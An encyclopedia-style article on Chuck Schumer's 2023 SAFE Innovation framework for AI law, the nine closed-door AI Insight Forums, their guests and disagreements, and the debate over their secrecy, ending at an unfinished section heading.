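# Chuck Schumer's SAFE Innovation framework, the 2023 AI Insight Forums and the 2024 Senate AI roadmap

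## Schumer's June 2023 plan for AI law

The SAFE Innovation framework is a short list of aims for United States law on artificial intelligence. Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, announced it in a speech in Washington on 21 June 2023. It had no legal force, and Schumer offered it as the starting point for bills that Senate committees would write. In the same speech he proposed the AI Insight Forums, meetings where outside experts would talk to senators about AI. Nine forums took place between September and December 2023, and in May 2024 Schumer and three other senators, two of them Republicans, published a 31-page roadmap that drew on the forums.

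### How a Senate bill normally moves

After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the standing committee with jurisdiction over its subject. A bill that touches several subjects almost always goes only to the committee whose subject predominates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). This arrangement suits AI poorly because AI affects commerce, defence, labour, copyright and health at once. The four senators behind the roadmap, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, gave this as their reason for working alongside the committees.

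The committee's chair decides which bills get attention, and many get none. The first formal step is often a hearing, which is public unless an exception applies. Witnesses submit written testimony at least a day ahead, summarise it aloud, and then take questions from senators in turn. Some committees' rules limit each senator to five minutes, but the Senate as a whole sets no limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). The committee must post a transcript or recording online within 21 business days. The decisive meeting is the markup, where members vote on amendments and then on whether to recommend the bill to the full Senate. A committee can hold a markup without a hearing.

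The majority leader, whom the larger party chooses, has special powers only on the Senate floor. The presiding officer recognises the leader ahead of other senators who want to speak, and by custom only the leader moves to take up a bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2019). A leader can therefore usually keep a bill from coming up, but passing one is harder. Any senator can filibuster, or prolong debate to prevent a vote, and ending a filibuster normally takes 60 of the 100 senators. Opponents can filibuster the motion to take up the bill as well as the bill itself. Democrats and the independents allied with them had 51 seats in 2023, so an AI bill that faced a filibuster would need at least nine Republican votes. The House, which Republicans controlled, would then have to pass the same text.

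### The spring of 2023

Schumer's personal involvement in AI law was unusual because Senate leaders usually leave the writing of bills to individual senators or committees, as Jalonick (2023) observed in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text on request, in November 2022. By April 2023, two months before his June speech, Schumer was circulating a first outline of AI rules under four headings: Who, Where, How and Protect. The outline would have required companies to let independent experts review and test an AI system before its release, and to give users the results, according to Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*. This requirement was firmer than anything in the June plan. Schumer spoke of preventing "potentially catastrophic damage to our country",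 and called the AI rules that China had issued that week a wake-up call.

Alarm about AI spread in May 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Senate panel on 16 May and asked Congress to regulate the industry. The White House brought in technology executives to discuss the dangers. At the end of the month, scientists and industry leaders, including senior executives at Microsoft and Google, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The European Union expected to approve its AI Act within the year.

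The signatories were referring to catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. People could cause such a catastrophe by misusing a system, for example to design a pathogen, or the system's own behaviour could cause it. Worries about loss of control often centre on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though the working group conceded in its roadmap that AGI has no widely agreed definition. Schumer did not use the term AGI in the June speech. He included "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" in a list of dangers that began with job losses, and he labelled one of the forum topics "doomsday scenarios".

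Schumer had recruited three partners before Altman testified, and the four first met the day after the testimony, in Schumer's office, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had been Schumer's chief Republican negotiator on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American semiconductor manufacturing. Mike Rounds of South Dakota was the senior Republican on the armed services subcommittee for cybersecurity. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat and an engineer, had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019. Young told Bloomberg Government that one of the scariest things he had learned was that AI might help someone develop a "wickedly lethal biological weapon".

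None of the four ran a committee that could mark up an AI bill. They could gather ideas and build support, and Rounds said the group was "not taking ownership of the concept". They also had to decide whether Congress should pass one large law or many small ones. Rounds floated a wide-ranging bill modelled on the annual defence authorisation act, which collects hundreds of provisions in one package. Don Beyer, a House Democrat, expected separate bills on bias, privacy and other subjects because comprehensive ones are "really hard to pass" (Axios, *Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation*, 2023).

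### Innovation first

Schumer gave the June speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan national security think tank. He said the framework followed months of talks with more than 100 developers, executives, scientists, workforce experts and advocates.

Schumer said in his prepared text, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, that innovation should be the "north star" of AI policy. He defended safety rules mainly as a way to protect innovation, arguing that if people believe companies are developing AI unsafely, they will turn against it and progress will slow or stop. This argument gives much less support to rules against dangers that few people have noticed, since public confidence in AI could stay high until the harm occurred. Schumer also argued that a company may not restrain itself if its competitors don't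 have to, a reason for rules that does not depend on public opinion.

Schumer left open how to promote innovation. He asked how much AI developers should collaborate and how much they should compete, whether the industry needs federal money or tax breaks at all, and how to balance private systems with open ones, which outsiders can inspect and build on. He also asked how government could keep the field open to firms other than a few giants.

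### Security, accountability and foundations

SAFE stands for Security, Accountability, Foundations and Explainability. Schumer used "security" to cover both the country and its workers. He warned that foreign adversaries, or domestic groups seeking extortion or political upheaval, might use American AI for their own purposes. He also warned of unemployment, and thought people living from one paycheck to the next were at greatest risk. He named trucking, manufacturing and energy as industries that could be next, and also mentioned sales, coding, banking and law. He compared AI with globalisation, which he said had raised total wealth but led to the loss of tens of millions of American jobs, while Congress was "far too slow" to help.

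Accountability covered how companies treat people. Schumer's examples were firms that use AI to track children's movements or damage their self-image, to exploit people with addictions or money troubles, or to hire with a racial bias. He also included copyright, saying that musicians, writers and artists should get credit and payment when someone else uses their work.

Schumer used "foundations" to mean democracy, above all elections. He warned that campaigns might soon release fabricated but believable footage of their opponents, and that chatbots could target millions of voters individually, "as early as next year", when the 2024 presidential election would be held. He also put China under this heading, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party might set the norms for AI if the United States did not.

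### Explainability

Schumer called explainability "perhaps the greatest challenge we face on AI". He wanted users who got an unexpected answer from an AI system to be able to find out, in terms anyone could understand, where it came from and why the system gave it rather than another possible answer. Without such explanations, he thought, Congress might not reach its other goals. For example, a job applicant rejected by a hiring program can hardly show bias without knowing what counted against them.

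It is hard to explain why these systems give the answers they do. A neural network, the type of program behind ChatGPT, computes its output from a huge set of numbers, billions in a large model, rather than from rules a programmer wrote down. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the network's output resembles the examples in its training data. When someone types a question, the program turns the words into numbers, runs them through many layers of arithmetic with the stored values, and calculates a probability for each possible next word. An engineer can look up every number in that calculation and still find nothing recognizable as a reason for the answer. The answer usually can't be traced to one document either, because each training text slightly shifted many of the same numbers.

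A week before the speech, Schumer had told the Senate that explainability was a research question at the edge of the technology, and that even top developers lacked "a firm grip" on how their systems work (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Vital All-Senators Briefing*). Of the two things he wanted users to learn, an answer's sources are easier to provide, since a system that looks up documents before answering can cite them. Explaining why a model favoured one answer over another is much harder. Asking the model does not settle it, because a chatbot can produce a plausible reason that has little to do with the calculation behind its answer.

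Schumer ruled out forcing companies to disclose their algorithms. He said these were developers' most valuable intellectual property, and that disclosure would stifle innovation and hand the technology to adversaries. He also said ordinary users needed only a plain explanation, not the inner workings. He was probably right about users, because publishing the numbers that make up a model would let a rival copy the product without helping users understand it. But he did not discuss the intermediate option of giving government inspectors or outside researchers confidential access.

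In the one-page version of the framework, Schumer shortened the fourth aim to "Explain" and worded it as an inquiry into what information the government needs from those who develop and deploy AI, and what the public needs to know. The page leaves out a requirement from his speech, in which he had said that Congress would "need to require companies" to build a system of explanations. ABC7 found him clear only on that requirement in a speech otherwise short of specific proposals.

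### What the framework left out

Neither the speech nor the one-page summary contained bill text or defined AI. The definition determines whom a law covers. A broad one includes spam filters and credit scores, while a narrow one can miss the next kind of system. Schumer named no agency to enforce the rules and no penalty for breaking them. He also left out the independent testing from the April outline and did not explain why.

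The plan was vague enough to be read in opposite ways. *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, took Schumer's "all-of-the-above approach" as a sign that a lot of regulation could be on its way. ABC7 reported that he acknowledged a consensus might emerge against major government intervention. Daniel Zhang, who managed policy work at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, defended the lack of detail, telling TechTarget that a framework gave policymakers time to understand the technology before they wrote specific laws. Schumer said that experts were not even sure which questions to ask. That was a fair excuse in June 2023, but it left all the detail to the steps that followed.

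### The forums and the summer briefings

The second half of the speech was about process. Schumer thought committee hearings too slow and disjointed to deal with AI on their own, and proposed the forums as a supplement. He listed ten topics:

- asking the right questions
- AI innovation
- copyright and intellectual property
- use cases and risk management
- workforce
- national security
- guarding against doomsday scenarios
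- AI's role in society
- transparency, explainability and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend)
- privacy and liability

In the discussion afterwards, Schumer mentioned nine forums and said there might be more, according to the transcript from CSIS (2023). He said committees would remain the "key drivers" of legislation and that he had already asked their chairs to look for common ground with the senior Republicans on each panel. Asked for a timeline, he said "months". Asked about AI laws abroad, he said none had captured the world's imagination and that other countries would follow a good American one.

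By then the working group had started to teach its colleagues the basics of AI. In a letter of 6 June, Schumer, Young and colleagues (2023) had invited all senators to three closed briefings, one each on the current state of AI, its future, and its use by the American military, intelligence agencies and foreign adversaries. Antonio Torralba, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the first on 13 June. Senators described it as "AI 101", according to the Washington Examiner's *‘AI 101’ briefing draws strong interest from senators*. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said afterwards that AI could make life better "if it doesn't kill us first".

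The classified session, planned as the last of the three, was held second, on 11 July. Senators heard from Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence, and two other officials in a secure room at the Capitol (Reuters, *US senators to get classified White House AI briefing Tuesday*). They left more worried about the technology and with no clear legislative plan (The Hill, *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing*). Schumer repeated that comprehensive legislation would take months.

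The final briefing, on 26 July, looked at where AI was heading. Its speakers came from the National Science Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and Argonne National Laboratory, as Schumer had announced in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*. In the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer’s third briefing on AI* (2023), Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said the session was about the great benefits of AI and, "overwhelmingly", the need to invest. The August recess followed, and the first forum was due in September.

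## The nine forums: guests, questions and disagreements

The forums ran behind closed doors from 13 September to 6 December 2023. The four members of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group hosted them and invited every other senator, along with staff. The topics loosely followed Schumer's June list. Copyright shared a session with transparency, and elections had their own forum despite not being a separate item on that list. The group later listed the dates and guests in an appendix to its roadmap.

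The first forum filled most of a day and the second took three hours. Later ones were shorter. Axios (2023) listed the fourth for 3 to 5 pm, and a week later it listed the fifth and sixth for two hours each.

| Forum | Date (2023) | Theme | Time | Main guests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13 September | General opening session | two sessions of three hours | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | three hours | 21 |
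| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | from 10:30 am | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 3 to 5 pm | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 10:30 am to 12:30 pm | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 2:30 to 4:30 pm | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | one session | 19 |
| 8 | 6 December | Catastrophic risk ("doomsday scenarios") | two hours from 10:30 am | 17 |
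| 9 | 6 December | National security | from 3 pm | 21 |

Outsiders know what happened in the forums mainly from guests who talked afterwards. Many of them spoke to the news site Tech Policy Press, whose *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) covered the whole series. These accounts are partial, since guests tended to recall the exchanges related to their own causes.

### The first forum

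Twenty-two guests took part on 13 September. Twelve were current or former technology executives, including Elon Musk of Tesla and X, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bill Gates. Two ran trade associations, for film studios and the aerospace industry, and three led unions. The other five came from civil-rights groups, non-profits concerned with the harms of technology, and one university. Technology executives made up more than half of the session, but Lazzaro (2023) was wrong to write in *2023’s most pleasant surprise* that it consisted only of powerful tech executives.

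The roadmap's appendix lists 31 people for the same day, rather than 22, because it includes deputies. According to Seddiq, in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, the plan was for all 22 guests to attend the morning session and for some executives to hand over to colleagues after lunch. The appendix lists two people from each of nine organisations. Palantir, for example, has both its chief executive, Alex Karp, and its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar. The nine extra names also account for the difference between the 165 guests in Lazzaro's total for the series and the 174 names in the appendix.

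More than 65 senators, about two-thirds of the chamber, attended the first forum, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer’s first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators*. Debbie Stabenow, the third-ranking Senate Democrat, said of AI, "I don't pretend to understand it", according to The Hill's *Tech CEOs, senators talk risks of AI, need for ‘safeguards’* (2023). Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told the press that she had expected "a nothingburger" and had learned a lot.

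Senators in the audience could not ask questions. Each guest spoke for three minutes on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion, according to *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to regulate AI* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). VentureBeat reported that Schumer said at an event in July that he wanted experts talking to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen". Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that senators had to "sit there and ask no questions" (Michigan Public, *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators to debate*, 2023). The day before the forum, Warren had called for an investigation of Musk over Ukraine's access to his Starlink satellites, but she got no chance to raise the issue there. The rule may have loosened later. Mike Capps, who runs the software company Howso and attended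 the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that he was surprised by "how strong the questions were", though he may have meant the hosts' questions.

In the best-known moment, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, confirmed his account. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*, Schumer took the vote as a message that "we have to try to act".

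The vote was weak evidence of support for any particular law because Schumer's question named no rule, agency or penalty. A guest who wanted regulators to apply existing consumer law to AI could say yes as easily as one who wanted a licence for every large model. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, came with prepared remarks against licensing, arguing that it would favour large, well-funded companies and limit competition. Other companies in the discussion favoured licences, and both they and Krishna raised their hands.

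Guests also disagreed over who should regulate AI. Some wanted Congress to create an AI agency, while others preferred to use existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the federal government. Rounds suggested something in between, a pool of AI specialists whom the agencies could share.

Zuckerberg raised another dispute, over open and closed models. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face hosts open models, told FedScoop that small firms need them because they can't start from scratch. Several guests spoke about existential risk, but Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher and the only academic invited, tried to steer attention to harms AI was already causing.

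Schumer said elections were the most urgent subject because Congress would have to act before the 2024 vote. No company made a new voluntary commitment. Eric Fanning, head of the Aerospace Industries Association, called the day "a framing conversation" and expected the later sessions to produce proposals.

### Research money and regulation

The second forum was smaller and had more venture capitalists. The week before, one of them, Marc Andreessen, had published a "techno-optimist manifesto" that, as Miller read it, appeared to equate regulating AI with murder. The other guests included Derrick Johnson, the head of the civil-rights group NAACP, and two academics, Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

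Schumer asked for a second show of hands, on whether AI innovation would need significant federal funding, and Venkatasubramanian told Time that all hands went up again. The figure under discussion was $32 billion a year outside defence. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body created by Congress, had recommended in 2021 that spending reach that level by doubling each year from $8 billion.

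The reported number of guests backing $32 billion grew over time. The day after the forum, Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Success Of The Second Bipartisan AI Insight Forum* that "just about everybody" thought $32 billion was "a floor, not a ceiling". In the roadmap the following May, the working group wrote that all attendees had agreed on at least the commission's levels. Venkatasubramanian, however, described a vote only on the general need for funding. Many of the guests worked for companies and universities that could hope to receive some of the money, so their support is not surprising.

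They agreed much less about how far regulation should go. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Miller that the tension was "very visible in the room" but did not seem insurmountable. Venkatasubramanian was pleasantly surprised that many business guests argued forcefully for rules.

Nelson questioned Schumer's division of innovation into a "transformational" kind, which produces things like new cures, and a "sustainable" kind, which limits AI's harms. She thought all of it needed to be transformational, because "the status quo is not sustainable". She wanted senators to ask how government could steer investment towards public goods such as better access to health care.

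The four hosts had already introduced their own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, around the time they announced this forum. It would set up a bug bounty programme to pay outsiders for finding software flaws. Its other provisions were mostly requests for reports on subjects such as data sharing and the use of AI in finance and the military.

### Unions and employers

Five of the fifteen guests at the workforce forum came from unions. Bonnie Castillo, executive director of National Nurses United, said that hospitals had tried for years to replace nurses' judgment with software. Her examples included systems in electronic health records that advise on treatment and platforms that assign shifts to temporary staff. She asked Congress to make employers show that such tools are safe and fair, and to guarantee nurses the right to bargain over them. Claude Cummings Jr., president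 of the Communications Workers of America, wanted a ban on abusive surveillance at work and a right to appeal an AI system's decision to a human.

Employers were more optimistic. Accenture, Indeed and Mastercard all sent executives, and all belong to TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies. TechNet used figures from the bank Goldman Sachs to argue that AI would complement 63 per cent of American jobs and leave another 30 per cent untouched, which leaves 7 per cent at risk of replacement. But much of Castillo's complaint concerned jobs in the 63 per cent, where nurses stay employed and software changes their work, and an estimate of how many jobs will survive doesn't address that.

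The union demands were weaker in the official summary. According to the working group, many participants stressed that employers should train their staff to use AI, and some noted that workers "should be consulted". The summary doesn't mention bargaining rights or a duty for employers to prove that their systems are safe. Later in November, Young said at an Axios event that he had expected more disagreement during the forums and now expected the parties to divide most over labour.

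Few senators heard the exchange in person. They were voting on amendments to a spending package that day, and staff filled most of the seats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*.

### Clearview AI and facial recognition

The fourth forum, held that same afternoon, drew the most criticism for a single invitation, to Hoan Ton-That, who runs the facial-recognition company Clearview AI. Critics accused the company of violating privacy by training its system on people's faces without their consent. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, compared his presence to "inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety". Schumer did not answer the Washington Examiner's questions about the invitation.

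Ton-That told the forum that Clearview had helped Ukraine identify Russian soldiers and that investigators had used its software to find child predators. A labour leader replied that others had used facial recognition to watch workers and identify protesters. Several people in the room told Miller that Ton-That got a notable amount of speaking time, partly because the format let guests speak more freely than witnesses can at a hearing.

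This left less time for other subjects. Sixteen guests shared two hours, an average of at most seven and a half minutes each. Representatives of financial firms spoke at length about the benefits of AI in banking. Dominique Harrison, a racial-equity consultant, wanted to respond that lending models can discriminate against borrowers and whole districts, but said there "wasn't enough time for me to raise my hand again". Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said she would have liked more discussion of how companies collect and measure their data.

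Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Miller that some AI products do not work for anyone, such as software that claims to judge job candidates from video. Testing such a product for bias between groups would miss the problem, so he proposed that companies disclose how well their systems perform and that lawmakers consider minimum standards for consequential decisions.

### Elections and watermarks

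At the fifth forum, the hosts split the time evenly between AI's risks to elections and its possible benefits. Schumer (2023) said in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* that the danger was "already happening" and pointed to deepfakes in Slovakia's election a few weeks earlier.

Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, described how two right-wing activists made 85,000 robocalls in 2020, mostly to Black Americans, to scare them out of voting by mail. The calls said that police and debt collectors would use the voters' details to find them. Existing voting-rights law was enough to punish the two men. Hewitt said that with AI they could have chosen their targets more precisely and cloned the voice of someone those voters trusted, and that no federal law covered that version of the scheme. He wanted developers to test AI tools before and after release, much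 as builders assess environmental impact.

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, drew the opposite lesson from such cases. She held that bad actors, not the technology, commit the intimidation, and that in many cases the law already covers it. The robocall case supports her on punishment, since the courts punished the two men without any AI law. But the punishment came after the calls had gone out, and Hewitt's proposal was about prevention.

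Watermarks, the remedy senators liked best, also divided the guests. A watermark is a signal in a picture, video or sound file that marks it as the work of AI. Some are visible, while others are readable only by software. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who chaired the committee responsible for federal elections, had one bill to require disclaimers on political adverts that use AI-generated images or video, and another, with two Republican co-sponsors, to ban materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates.

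Yael Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, argued that labelling AI-generated pictures of the war between Israel and Hamas did not stop the harm once people spread them online. Adobe, which also had a representative at the forum, had been selling such pictures and had labelled them as synthetic when it licensed them. Amy Cohen, who represented state election directors, added that a label does little unless an ordinary viewer can read it without special tools. Huddleston worried instead that a law could be so broad that automatic captions on a campaign video would trigger a warning.

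Meta announced that day that it would require disclosure of AI in political adverts. Microsoft had announced its own election measures and endorsed Klobuchar's proposed ban the day before. Both companies had staff at the forum. Klobuchar welcomed the steps but said the country couldn't rely on voluntary measures.

### Liability and Section 230

Privacy took up the first hour of the sixth forum and produced little conflict. Most guests thought AI law would need privacy rules because AI systems depend on personal data. They differed mainly on what Congress should do first. Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation, told Congress to pass a general consumer privacy law right away and make any later AI law consistent with it. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning professor and an executive at the medical software company Abridge, preferred narrow rules for particular uses.

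In the second hour, most of the argument was about Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from lawsuits over material their users post. It was unclear whether the law covers chatbots, which generate their own answers, but from other people's text and at a user's request.

Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, argued that Section 230 should not protect generative systems because they create content. Many guests agreed. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared generative AI to a search engine, which also produces results from a user's request and outside sources. His organisation asked Congress to amend the law to protect generative AI, partly because it feared that lawsuits would discourage innovation. The comparison is strongest when a chatbot summarises a page it has found, and weaker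 when it invents a false accusation against a real person, because the victim then has no outside source to sue.

Removing the protection would still leave open who pays for harm. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told senators that one company may assemble the training data, another build the model, and a third sell the application. Lawmakers would also have to choose between strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was, and negligence, under which it pays only if it was careless. Jain said that most guests would put the burden on whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. The principle is sensible but settles few cases by itself, because the companies will disagree about who that was.

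Surman was surprised that there was no fight over open models. He had expected some guests to present them as a threat to national security, as some big AI companies did in public, but the discussion turned to what responsible release would look like.

### Copyright and digital likeness

The most direct clash between two organisations came at the seventh forum, between actors and film studios. The Hollywood actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had just won contract terms that gave its members substantial control over digital replicas (AI copies of a performer's face or voice). Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, asked for a federal property right in voice and likeness and endorsed the draft NO FAKES Act.

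Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the studios, accepted that Congress could consider protecting performers against replacement without permission. But he wanted any law to be narrow and said the draft needed stronger free-speech protections before the studios could support it. The MPA also objected to proposals to require "made with AI" labels on film scenes, which it thought might be unconstitutional compelled speech. The two sides disagreed less about whether to protect actors than about how much freedom film-makers should keep.

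Jon Schleuss, the president of the NewsGuild, a union for news workers, said AI companies had copied nearly everything on news websites to train their models, in breach of the sites' terms. He added that outsiders couldn't measure the full extent of the copying because the companies don't disclose their training material. The companies' defence was fair use, which allows some copying without permission under American copyright law. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, questioned a premise of that defence, telling the forum that companies may say they can't train without huge amounts of data, but that "they just don't know how to do it".

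Rudin also had the most specific answer to Schumer's question about explainability. She builds interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow, and wanted a law against unexplainable "black box" models in high-stakes fields such as health care and criminal justice, unless nobody can make an equally accurate interpretable model. Because of that exception, the law would not require anyone to give up accuracy for explanation. It would suit systems that score defendants or patients much better than it would suit chatbots, which had no interpretable equivalent of similar ability.

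### Defence spending and civil liberties

The last forum, on 6 December, covered national security and followed a morning forum on catastrophic risk. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today’s Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*, Schumer called national security "one of the most critical and urgent areas of AI". Among the 21 guests, Miller counted two from civil-society groups, one from a union and many from defence and technology firms. She judged this perhaps the least balanced of the nine forums. Schumer mentioned China or the Chinese eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words, then put his first questions to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt and most of the industry guests asked for more government money to develop military AI.

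Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said that national security agencies had "raced to deploy AI" while enforceable safeguards had barely begun to develop. The principles for responsible use published by the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security were voluntary. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute and the other civil-society guest, listed the exemptions that intelligence and defence bodies already had from the government's own AI rules. The ACLU feared a two-tier system in which the most secretive uses of AI had the weakest rules.

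Matthew Biggs, who leads a union of federal engineers and technical staff, objected when companies urged the government to make "big bets" on AI. He reminded them that they were talking about billions of dollars of public money and called for strict oversight. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, thought critics had misjudged the other guests. She told Miller that nobody proposed adopting AI "willy nilly" and that responsible use was the background to the whole discussion.

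Miller's sources told her that the forum spent little time on whether to raise military AI spending at all. The working group's summary covers this side even less. It records agreement that the United States must stay ahead of its adversaries and that this requires robust investment, and it doesn't mention civil liberties.

### The balance of guests

After six forums, Miller counted 108 guests, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. Industry's overall share was about 41 per cent, well below its share at the first forum, where about 60 per cent of the guests were prominent technology figures. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth forum, disliked the make-up of the first and was glad that later ones were more diverse, but she noted that the first was probably the most visible.

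Miller's "civil society" category, however, included unions and civic groups as well as think tanks as far apart as the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, so those 40 or so people were not a united counterweight to the companies. Unions had 13 of the 127 places at the first seven forums, and eight of those were at the sessions on the workforce and on copyright. The other forums usually had one union representative or none.

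The appendix lists at least five guests who attended more than one forum, though Miller wrote that only two speakers had. Karp, Schmidt and Fanning attended the first forum and the later one on national security. Ylli Bajraktari, who works with Schmidt at a think tank on technology and national security, attended the first and second, and Amanda Ballantyne of the union federation AFL-CIO attended the second and eighth. Microsoft had someone at four of the nine.

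The balance among senators also shifted toward Democrats. For the last five forums, Miller's attendance lists name only one Republican besides Rounds and Young: Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, at the ninth. The other senators listed were Democrats or Angus King, an independent who sits with them. The lists may miss people who dropped in briefly, as Capps saw several do at the seventh forum. Still, few of the Republicans whose votes a contested AI bill would need seem to have heard the later discussions in person, though their staff may have. Capps saw around 80 congressional aides in the room taking notes.

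## Why the forums were closed, and the objections

In his June speech, Schumer argued against relying on ordinary hearings but gave no reason for keeping the public out of the forums. He said that if senators took turns asking questions "five minutes at a time, on different issues", AI would have evolved into something new before Congress acted. He wanted experts who disagreed to sit in one room and do "years of work in a matter of months". VentureBeat noticed that he also did not mention that the forums would be closed when he described how they would run at a July event. The announcement of the first forum promised a readout afterward.

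### The organisers' reasons

The format saved time by seating some twenty people at one table and giving each a few minutes. In twelve weeks the senators heard from about 165 guests, which would have taken a committee 33 hearings with five witnesses at each. But a committee could use the same format in public, since the Senate has no chamber-wide five-minute rule.

Rounds said that closing the meeting would prevent "grandstanding" in front of cameras and let senators feel "comfortable" asking about a subject they might not know well, according to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*. His point about comfort did not fit the first forum well, because senators there could submit only written questions. In the roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group said it wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among guests who were "too often siloed from one another", with senators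 as moderators. Schumer defended the format by comparing it with the process that had produced the CHIPS and Science Act, according to Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*.

The organisers never proposed to replace public hearings. Schumer told the first forum that once senators had listened and learned, "we will rely on our committees to lead the way" (prepared text in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*). Richard Blumenthal, who was working on AI legislation with the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, defended Schumer on the same ground: "We're not supplanting the committee structure."

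They kept to this. Miller counted three Senate panels that held hearings on AI in the week of the first forum. One of them, a Judiciary subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley, met the day before the forum, and its full transcript is online. After the last forum, the four hosts said committees would hold hearings on possible bills. Rounds said the group had "five or six" in mind but wouldn't name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

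### Whether privacy made people more candid

Several senators and guests liked how the forums turned out. Cynthia Lummis, who had missed all three of the summer briefings, left the first forum with a full notebook and told Raw Story that it had introduced her to ideas such as auditing AI systems. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, had expected "a lot of sniping" and found the meeting cordial. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, thought it mattered most that the meeting had happened at all, because competitors "don't sit down and talk to each other". Mike Capps, the software executive who came to the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that the senators who turned up were there to learn and that nobody was trying for a "partisan zinger TV moment".

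These comments show that the meetings were polite and informative, but they are weaker evidence that people said things in private that they would not have said in public. The best-known guests seem to have said much the same in both places. Tech Brew (2023) reported that Zuckerberg released a script of his prepared remarks. Musk told reporters outside that there was "some chance", above zero, that AI would kill everyone. Lummis was struck by Musk's phrase "civilization risk", which she had never heard, but he had told Fox News earlier that year that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". She might have learned as much by attending a public hearing.

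The later forums offer somewhat better evidence, because Mark Surman of Mozilla found their discussion of open models much calmer than the public one. But the looser format also helped the head of Clearview AI take up so much of the fourth forum.

The forums were only partly private, because guests were free to talk afterwards, and many did. Maya Wiley, the head of a civil-rights coalition, discussed the first forum on CNN, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology did so on a podcast. Executives therefore had to assume that a rival at the table might repeat anything sensitive they said. Only the July briefing was classified, although a *Fortune* (2023) piece on researchers' complaints described the forums as "considered classified".

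### Critics in the Senate

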